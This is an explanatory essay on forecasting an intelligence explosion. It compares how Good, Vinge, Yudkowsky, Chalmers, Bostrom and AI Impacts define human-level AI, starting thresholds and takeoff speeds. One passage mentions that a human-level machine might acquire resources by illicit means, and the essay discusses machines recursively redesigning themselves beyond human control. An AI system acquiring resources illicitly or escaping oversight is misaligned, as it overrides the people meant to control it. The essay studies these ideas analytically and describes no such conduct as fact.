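# Human-level AI as a baseline for forecasting the singularity

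## What a forecast of the singularity measures

In artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines take over designing better machines, each generation builds a smarter one, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. The idea dates from the early decades of computing. Statisticians, computer scientists, novelists and philosophers have predicted dates for it, several of which have passed.

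A forecast date for the singularity rests on a comparison with people. Someone who predicts "human-level" machines by 2030 could mean machines that match an ordinary adult, the cleverest person alive, or a whole scientific community, and machines could reach these levels decades apart. The forecaster also has to decide how good machines must be before runaway improvement begins, and how far that improvement must go before it counts as a singularity.

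### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, which could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

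Good's definition sets the bar well above human level. A machine that matched a typical adult would not qualify, and neither would one that matched the best living mathematician at mathematics and the best living engineer at engineering, because Good required it to outperform everyone at everything by a wide margin. His argument depends on this high bar. Machine design is one of the activities at which the machine must excel by definition, so Good needed no separate evidence that it would be a superb designer. A lower bar would make that evidence necessary, because most adults cannot design a computer and a machine that merely equalled them might not be able to either.

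Even with the high bar, a more intelligent machine may not be a correspondingly better designer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed Good's argument premise by premise and found that its most crucial assumption is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Good had earlier set a lower threshold. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, by Coefficient Giving, quotes a 1959 report in which he wanted only a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, for people to set it to work on a better one. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described how engineers would first build a machine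 with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one at the level of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would advance explosively. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Within six years, the same author raised the level of machine he expected to start the explosion, from one that can do the design job, to an infant genius, to one far beyond every human being. His predicted date also moved later, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He stated the three guesses with different degrees of confidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from requiring a more capable machine.

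### Three meanings of the word

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Chalmers credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with introducing the present usage of "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. The best-known statement of the idea is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

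Vinge's threshold was greater-than-human intelligence, which he had little doubt would follow shortly after human equivalence. He also considered routes other than AI. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

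By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken up Good's argument, separated three of them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each, he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

- Accelerating change. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can read off the arrival of AI with fair precision. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the main advocate. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reckoned that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at today's rate would take only 25 years.
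- An event horizon. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will be stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form it is absolutely unpredictable, since nobody can work out what a superhuman mind would do without being as clever as it is. Yudkowsky's comparison was with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally strong player could foresee. This is Vinge's sense.
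- An intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can produce greater intelligence the loop closes. In the strong form each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates.

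He argued that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends an exponential curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes both that events beyond that point are predictable and that the new minds will not bend the curve upwards.

The choice of meaning also changes what a forecast predicts. A smooth acceleration has no natural starting point, and a prediction horizon depends as much on the person predicting as on the machines. An intelligence explosion has a beginning, a mechanism and a result, all observable in principle. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends far above human ability. Chalmers used nearly the same sense, which he distinguished from a looser one (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences) and a stricter one (speed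 and intelligence going to infinity). David Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes that such an explosion is likely, uses a similar definition, in which artificial agents improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers.

### Baseline, starting threshold and endpoint

To predict when the singularity will happen, a forecaster has to define a human baseline, a starting threshold and an endpoint. The baseline is the human performance that the forecaster compares machines with. The threshold is the level or kind of machine ability at which the intelligence explosion begins. The endpoint is the level that the forecaster counts as the singularity, and takeoff is the time between the threshold and the endpoint.

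The threshold for an intelligence explosion need not be the human baseline. In 1965, Good measured machines against the cleverest person and placed the start of his explosion far above that level. Chalmers allowed that an explosion could in principle start far below human level, from a system that had less than human intelligence overall but could improve itself, though he thought it far from obvious that such systems exist. Endpoints are defined even less precisely. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, meaning intelligence "of far greater than human levels", and writers who use the term "superintelligence" disagree about how far above human level it must be.

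Forecasts that leave these things unstated are hard to compare. In 2010, Chalmers listed four well-known ones. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. These dates are not all for the same event. AI could match humans across a range of mental tasks by 2030, as Kurzweil predicted, while Good's ultraintelligent machine was still decades away, so an average of the four dates would mix forecasts of different events.

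### What a human baseline leaves to choose

The baseline involves the most decisions of the three, although it looks the simplest. Open Philanthropy (2016), the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, gave two examples of how these decisions depend on the forecaster's purpose. Someone interested in jobs might ask when machines will be able to replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, with 12 months of training and at the cost of a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in each, with one month of training and at any cost. Both are reasonable readings of "human level". A machine could meet the second description but fail the first for years because it was too expensive or could not do most jobs.

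The human baseline can vary in the number of people as well as their talent. It could be a typical adult, a professional, the best living individual, an organisation or all of humanity. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) set separate milestones for a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving capacity in the fields it was built for, a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and a machine with many times that community's capacity. He estimated that getting from the first milestone to the second would take about ten years, the time needed to build ten thousand copies of the machine while hardware costs halved roughly every four years. The third would take about eleven more years. On his figures, choosing all computer scientists rather than one as the baseline moves "human level" back by about a decade with no change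 in the technology.

He also doubted that a community should be treated as ten thousand times one person. Two scientists who communicate well achieve far more than twice what one does, and the parts of a single large machine would share information much more fully than people can by talking. He therefore suspected that his estimate of the machine size needed to equal the community was too high by a factor of three to ten, and probably much more.

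Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its speed and the resources it uses. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind that would think slowly because its hardware was weaker than a brain. Such a mind has reached human level only if the forecaster ignores speed. He called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed only "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. By that measure, a machine that needs a thousand times the resources to match a person's results is much less intelligent than the person.

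The human baseline also depends on which tools the person may use. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. A machine might beat a person working unaided but lose to the same person with a computer. If the person may also use AI, the machine has to beat a team that includes a similar machine, and the baseline rises with every new model.

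The baseline needs to specify which year's humans it refers to, because people may become more capable through better software, brain implants, drugs or genetic change. If a forecaster compares machines with whatever humans exist at the time, the baseline can change. Chalmers used current human standards for this reason. He also grouped sufficiently intelligent people who have artificial additions to their minds with machines.

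### How much the baseline can matter

A calculation from 1996 shows how much an answer can depend on these choices. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubles about every two years, and supposed that each doubling takes two years of work by researchers thinking at human speed. If machines reach human equivalence and take over the research, their speed doubles after two years. They can then do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4), so in this calculation speed becomes infinite four years after human equivalence.

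Suppose instead that somebody announces "human-level AI" when machines can do everything a researcher does, but only at a tenth of the speed, and that these machines have to do all the work alone. Work that would take human researchers two years would then take the machines twenty.

| Doubling of speed | Start at human speed | Start at a tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 20 years |
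| Second | 1 year | 10 years |
| Third | 6 months | 5 years |
| Fourth | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Whole series | 4 years | 40 years |

In general, machines that start at *s* times human speed need 4/*s* years. Machines that start at a tenth of human speed therefore need 40 years. Three doublings bring them to 0.8 of human speed after 35 years, and they pass human speed with the fourth, after 37.5. Two forecasters could agree on all of these facts and still report takeoffs of 4 and 40 years, because one of them started measuring earlier.

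The tenfold gap holds only if the machines work alone. If human researchers continue at their old pace and the two efforts simply add, the slow machines need a little under 8 years in total and the human-speed ones about two and a half. The baseline of two years per doubling is the pace of an entire industry, which one machine as good as one engineer would barely change, so "human equivalence" has to mean equivalence to that industry's whole research workforce.

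Solomonoff had dealt with both points eleven years earlier. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community alone counting as 1. He wrote *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for the yearly spending on machine researchers:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Each year's spending buys machine researchers at the current price, which falls faster as the research community grows. He set *A* at 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only humans are at work. With any positive spending, the size of the community then goes to infinity in a finite time. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending would buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with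 a hundredth about 21 and a half. A hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the wait less than fivefold because people keep improving the technology in the meantime.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, since infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He said only that a hundredfold growth in 11 years seemed very likely. The 1996 arithmetic calls for the same caution because it assumes that no physical limit stops the doublings. Chalmers pointed out that accepted physics implies such a limit, though he thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near it.

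It also assumes that only thinking takes time. But making faster chips requires building factories, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies chip production as the stage with the longest delays and the one AI will probably automate last. If every doubling includes a fixed delay, the series no longer has a finite sum, however fast the designers think. With one extra year of construction per doubling, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold gain) would take about 14 years instead of just under 4.

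The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected at once when Yudkowsky put forward a version of the argument on a mailing list. He replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that it would take a more detailed argument to show that power doubles with every two years of subjective time. Yudkowsky (1998) gave up the arithmetic as a description of what would happen, writing to a mailing list that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He conceded that nothing justified assuming an endless run of doublings or AIs with exactly human abilities. At that time he thought the arithmetic erred on the slow side, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence as opposed to speed, and he expected the singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI of transhuman scientific ability. Chalmers notes that by 2010 the article carried the label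 "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed either the estimate of 2021 or the argument from hardware trends behind it.

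## The view that an intelligence explosion starts at general human equivalence

Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic began on the day machines equalled people. Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, whom Thorstad names among the philosophers who have defended the singularity hypothesis at length, also organise their accounts around that day. But in neither of their accounts does a machine as clever as an ordinary adult set off the explosion by itself.

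The argument for this threshold is that people have built AI systems, so human abilities are enough for the work, but nobody knows which of those abilities are unnecessary. Research takes reading, programming, a sense of which experiments are worth running and the ability to explain results to colleagues. A machine that lacked one of these would need a person to supply it, while one that matched capable people across the whole range would not. Its owners could also run as many copies as their computers allowed and speed them up with better chips, which they can't do with human researchers. An intelligence explosion might start before general human equivalence, but a forecast that uses this threshold is unlikely to put the start too early.

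AI would probably be level with people only briefly, if at all. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that a machine's skills develop at different rates. On this reasoning, the first machine to match people at every skill would already surpass them at most skills, and by a wide margin at many. Any machine built in 2015, for example, would have been far better than people at arithmetic.

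### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious or really understands anything. Making a machine ten times faster, with no other change, does not raise its level.

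The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers consistently refused to define any of these terms. Chalmers did define them in print, but only by comparison with people and a mouse, and he gave no unit for the gaps between them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centred to measure what it is meant to. Chalmers replied that it would at least measure something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

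His argument has three premises.

- Equivalence. There will be AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries.
- Extension. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- Amplification. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought a decision not to continue was more likely than a disaster or a shortage. The proviso makes his conclusion a claim about what people and machines will be able to do, so a treaty that permanently stopped AI research would not refute it, though it would invalidate any forecast date derived from it.

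Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. The first was that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose and others have denied that any computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers replied that engineers need not restrict themselves to computers, because if brains use some unusual quantum process, an artificial system could use it too. His second argument was that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

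Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have needed such extreme luck that it evolved on very few planets. Anyone able to ask the question must live on one of those planets, so the fact that intelligence evolved here is weak evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers still took the argument seriously, but he relied mainly on brain emulation. That was an awkward choice, because he had already said that emulation might reach human level and go no further.

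### Brain emulation and the extension premise

Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition, so the extension premise depends on whether the method that produces AI will be extendible. He expected that it would be, because nearly every program written so far has had room for improvement, and researchers who reached AI through machine learning or artificial evolution could refine the algorithm and run it for longer.

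Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot be improved to exceed it. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarked, better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit. Engineers could improve crude early emulations by copying the brain in more detail, but once an emulation of an average adult behaves like the original, more detail would not make it more intelligent than that adult.

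Chalmers thought that emulation would still speed up the search for an extendible method. Suppose a laboratory emulates one good AI researcher, makes a thousand copies and runs each at ten times human speed. The copies would do ten thousand researcher-years of work every calendar year. None of them would be an AI+, since each would be no more intelligent than the original, but together they might discover how to modify an emulated brain, or learn enough about how brains work to build something better. The step from AI to AI+ would then be a research project with an enormous staff and an unknown length. The claim that AI+ would arrive "soon after" AI would be a guess about how hard that project is, and the definition of extendibility doesn't support it.

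The same example gives reason to doubt the rule that speed does not count. In his reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Chalmers imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thought it would be many levels above people, with a gap of "at least human:dog" if not human to mouse. By that standard, a large and fast enough population of emulations could come close to superintelligence even if none of them were AI+.

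McDermott had also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the premise needs only a small, finite extension, from AI to AI+, and that he expected cleverer systems to find new methods after that. An opponent could still hold that human intelligence is at a ceiling, or at a local peak with no easy path to higher intelligence. Chalmers could not rule this out, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so near the maximum.

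The leading recent AI systems came from machine learning, and their developers have repeatedly improved them by refining the algorithms and training for longer, much as Chalmers expected of an extendible method. This makes the emulation problem less pressing than it was in 2010, but a version of it could still arise. A model that learns only by imitating human writing might level off near the best human work. To improve it further, developers would have to train it on tasks where they can reward better-than-human results, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

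### The induction from AI+ to AI++

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turned Good's argument into a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be human or artificial. Let *δ* be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds its creator by at least *δ*. If *I* stands for intelligence, then

$$I(\mathrm{AI}_{n+1}) \geq I(\mathrm{AI}_n) + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(\mathrm{AI}_n) \geq I(\mathrm{AI}_0) + n\delta$$

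and a long enough series arrives at AI++. McDermott protested that a series of ever smaller gains can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that the definitions exclude this, since every step is at least *δ*. The substantive question is whether each system really can produce the next one.

Here he needed the assumption about design capacity that he called the proportionality thesis and considered the most crucial in Good's argument. AI₀ was clever enough to design AI₁, which is cleverer than AI₀ by *δ*. If the thesis is true, the best system that AI₁ can design will therefore be cleverer by *δ* than the best that AI₀ could design. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and all its successors.

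The thesis matters because machines could keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. To ensure that the steps add up to superintelligence, Chalmers suggested treating *δ* as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But suppose that returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations followed.

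The 49 generations also have to pass quickly. At one a year they would take about half a century, and at one every five years nearly two and a half centuries, which is much too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers expected AI+ systems to run on much faster hardware than brains, which would shorten each step. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, for as many generations as superintelligence requires, and he did not claim that it holds for all possible systems or indefinitely.

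His main evidence was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He took the difference in their design capacity to be relatively small, yet it led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". This suggests that a little extra ability can matter a great deal in design, but it does not show proportionality, because Turing's computers were far less intelligent than Turing. The thesis requires that a designer can produce something more intelligent than itself, and that a better designer can exceed itself by at least as much again.

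There is also a problem with the scale. Chalmers admitted that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore confined it to measures that agree reasonably well with intuition. But people have intuitions about the gap between a dull person and a clever one, and hardly any about the gap between two systems that are both far beyond Einstein, so the restriction gives little help in the upper part of the series. (He also offered a version of the argument that needs no single measure of intelligence.)

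A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher is someone whom existing teachers have taught to teach better than any of them. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers took the parody seriously. He doubted that ordinary training could produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he expected the limits of pupils' brains to bring diminishing returns eventually. AI design may well differ from teaching in these respects, since computers, unlike pupils' brains, can be enlarged. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make an explosion likely.

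Chalmers said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a symposium of 26 articles had focused on it.

### Human equivalence comes before the recursion

The recursion in Chalmers's argument begins when AI₁, which is by definition an AI+, starts designing its successor. The argument does not require a system at the AI level to design anything. In the extension premise, people improve the method, and the human-level machine is useful mainly as proof that they have found one worth improving. The Turing comparison supports this reading, since the average human in it designs nothing of importance.

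Forecasters who accept the same argument can therefore choose different dates for the start of the takeoff. Suppose AI arrives in 2035, AI+ in 2050 and AI++ in 2060, which would fit Chalmers's "within decades" at both steps. The takeoff lasts 25 years if measured from human equivalence and ten if measured from AI+, when machines begin to design their successors. If Grace is right that the first machine with every human skill would be far above human level at many of them, the interval between AI and AI+ could be very short, and the two figures would be nearly equal.

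### Bostrom's baseline and takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a human baseline as the intellectual capability of "a representative human adult" who can use the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries at the time. He defined takeoff as the transition from this level to superintelligence, so it begins at human level whether or not the machine is helping to improve itself.

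*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, sets out the three speeds that he distinguished. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. His reasons come from a simple equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

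Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is. If a project doubles its effort while the difficulty halves, intelligence grows four times as fast.

Bostrom expected the effort put into improving a machine to rise around human level, and the difficulty of improving it to fall. A machine with human abilities would attract interest and investment, which would raise the effort. The difficulty might fall because the machine could read the whole internet quickly, or because its owners could buy far more hardware for it. The machine's own contribution becomes the main source of improvement only later, at the point he called crossover. As in Chalmers's argument, people do much of the work early in the takeoff. Bostrom could therefore start his takeoff at the level of a representative adult, who knows nothing about AI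 research.

He was also more hopeful than Chalmers about brain emulation. Before the first human-level emulation, progress would depend on expensive scanning and on interpreting the images. Afterwards, researchers could improve emulations by changing their software and could find new ways to organise the emulated workers, so progress would probably get easier for a while before diminishing returns set in. This is consistent with Chalmers's view that a more accurate copy is no more intelligent, because engineers could try other improvements once the copy was accurate.

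*Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the argument for a fairly quick takeoff in ten steps and identifies one as the most controversial. Bostrom appears to assume either that the extra effort around human level would produce explosive growth by itself, or that crossover would be close. The guide's writer was not convinced. All sorts of projects receive more effort without starting to contribute as much to their own progress as the rest of the world does, and Bostrom gave no figures to suggest that AI would be different.

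The sources of easy improvement are also open to question. In the discussion below the guide, one participant asked why a machine wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level, since reading would help it get there. A project would likewise have bought cheap hardware already if it helped. Another participant suggested that less capable machines might be unable to use such resources at all, so that the resources became useful suddenly, but conceded that this sudden change would need explaining. The history of language models supports the first participant's point about reading, because developers trained them on a large part of the public internet while they were still well below human level at most tasks. By the time such a system reaches human level, it will have little of the internet left to read.

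The guide offers one rough test of whether more money speeds up progress. Rich countries' funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis of 1979, yet several measures of progress in renewable technology continued on nearly straight lines. This is a single case from outside software, and the writer had not looked into it further, but it does show that a surge of investment need not speed up a technology.

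### Tests for human level

A forecast needs a way to tell when a machine has reached the threshold, and "as intelligent as an average human" does not provide one. *What is AGI?*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four tests in what looked like increasing order of difficulty. The first is a version of the Turing test, in which a program has to persuade half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures. In the coffee test, a robot has to go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee and the machine. This test grew out of a prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that nobody would ever build such a robot. In the robot college student test, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as the other students do and earn a degree.

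Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed the hardest of the four in 2005. To pass his employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his sample of 22 jobs, which includes receptionist, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He proposed to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. He also relaxed the test to require only the ability to automate a job, whether or not anyone has automated it, partly because many existing jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. In later lecture slides, Nilsson listed the employment test with the Turing test under the question of how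 anyone would know that a computational system was intelligent.

Nilsson's test is much clearer than a comparison with an average person, and MIRI leaned towards it, but it has two weaknesses as a marker for the start of an explosion. At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, and a machine could be very good at designing AI without being able to wash dishes. The test also gives every job the same weight, so a system that could do only the programmer's job would score less than 5%, although programming is probably the job on the list that matters most for building better machines.

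MIRI suggested making the test more definite with a vocational examination for each important job, such as the written and practical tests for a commercial driving licence. No single person could pass a long list of them without a lifetime of training, but a machine with general intelligence, near-perfect memory and no need for sleep might. Writing for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis cautioned that people design examinations to tell human candidates apart, and so take for granted the abilities that all candidates share. A driving examiner, for example, does not check whether the candidate understands that a child may run into the road after a ball. A machine could pass without these abilities, and its result would then overstate how close it was to doing the job.

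The best-known definition of human-level AI comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In 2016 and 2022, the group told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts, 2014). It asked them to ignore intrinsically human aspects of tasks, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put almost the same questions to 2,778 researchers. Because the wording has hardly changed, a change in the definition is unlikely to explain a shift in the answers between surveys.

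The HLMI definition sets a very high bar because it requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers. AI Impacts gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser because they are so cheap, although their haircuts remain slightly worse in some respects. Those machines would not meet the definition. If the same were true of one task in every occupation, people could lose all their jobs to machines before HLMI arrived. The definition also doesn't specify which human workers the machines must beat. If it means the best ones, a machine that qualifies as HLMI is roughly an AI+ in Chalmers's sense, and a forecaster who adds a few decades to a survey date for HLMI to allow for the step from AI to AI+ would be counting that step twice.

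### Human level at what cost

The phrase "more cheaply" sets a limit on cost, which most definitions leave unspecified. Grace distinguished a machine that replicates human thinking at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human, and thought the first might plausibly arrive years earlier. She suggested that people often imagine the two as one event because they have no separate words for them.

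Suppose the first machine to equal a good AI researcher costs $10,000 an hour to run, 100 times as much as the researcher, who costs $100. If the machine's cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the researcher's in 2 years. If it falls threefold a year, this takes 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). The wait is longer if the machine is slower than the researcher. At a tenth of the researcher's speed, it needs ten hours to do one hour of human work, so the work costs 1,000 times as much.

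| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for parity if the machine works at human speed | Wait for parity if it works at a tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 10 years |

Until its cost falls, the machine would add little to the pace of research. A laboratory with a billion dollars a year to spend could employ 5,000 people at $100 an hour, if each works 2,000 hours. The same money would buy the output of only 50 researchers from a machine that works at human speed and costs $10,000 an hour. Once the machine costs the same as a person, the budget would buy the output of 5,000 researchers. After a further tenfold fall in cost it would buy the output of 50,000, which is more people than the laboratory could recruit and train. This is why AI Impacts links human level at human cost to jobs, very fast economic growth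 and the possibility that ordinary AI development ramps up into an intelligence explosion.

AI Impacts considers human level at any cost the relevant concept for predicting how people will respond to an expensive human-level machine, or whether the machine would acquire resources by illicit means. This concept is also more relevant than human level at human cost to the early part of Bostrom's takeoff, since investors might respond to a convincing demonstration long before the system was cheap enough to employ. A recursion in which machines take over most of the research, however, requires machines that are affordable in large numbers or so much better than people that a few are enough.

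The wait could be short. AI Impacts observed, on a page last updated in 2022, that few applications of AI then cost more than ten times as much to run as a human. A tenfold gap would take one year to close at the faster rate in the example and 2.1 years at the threefold rate. But AI Impacts also noted that some applications cost more than that and that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person, so it did not think anyone could usefully estimate the delay in general. Survey dates for HLMI already include this wait because the definition requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so the first machine to match people at any cost would come earlier.

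## The view that it starts when AI can do AI research

Nilsson's employment test gives a programmer's job the same weight as a dishwasher's. Many forecasters would give almost all the weight to programmers and others who build AI, because their work produces better AI. On this view, an intelligence explosion starts when AI can do AI research, even if the same system could not run a kitchen, win a court case or pass for human in conversation.

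The argument for general human equivalence was that nobody knows which human abilities AI research can do without. If research needs nearly all of them, AI will reach both thresholds together. If it needs only a few, machines could spend years improving themselves while failing at most of Nilsson's jobs, and a forecaster who waited for general equivalence would date the start too late. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the possibility that effort will go into automating AI research rather than broad economic uses, so that progress speeds up before most of the world knows about it.

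### One capacity in place of intelligence

Chalmers worked out the logic of this view for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. He replaced intelligence with two narrower capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more *G* is at least proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. *H* is a capacity people care about that rises when *G* rises far enough. He suggested programming ability as an example of *G* and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of *H*. He argued that if people can build a system with more *G* than they have, *G* will explode unless something intervenes, and *H* will follow.

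Write *G*(*x*) for the amount of the capacity that *x* has, and *G′*(*x*) for the largest amount that *x* can build into another system. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from people, if

$$G'(\text{people}) > G(\text{people}) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \;\text{ whenever } G(a) > G(b)$$

Here *a* and *b* can be people or any systems in the series of improving designs that people start. Suppose people can build a program that is 10% better at programming than they are. By the second condition, that program can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so can each of its successors. This applies the proportionality thesis to an ability that engineers can test.

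The link between *G* and *H* can be much looser. Chalmers required only that a large enough increase in *G* always produce some increase in *H*. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold rise in *H* takes a thousandfold rise in *G*. If programming ability grew by 10% per generation, it would reach a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, but the kind of reasoning people cared about would not reach that level until the 73rd.

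The threshold for starting an explosion depends on *G* alone, while the endpoint that most people think of as a singularity concerns *H*, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace. Programming ability could therefore explode without producing anything that most people would call a singularity. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle. He considered it an open question how closely such abilities are correlated with *G*, but suspected that enough of them are to make an explosion interesting. He also pointed out that *G* could lead to *H* indirectly. An excellent designer of AI might not be happy, for instance, but might still be able to design happy systems.

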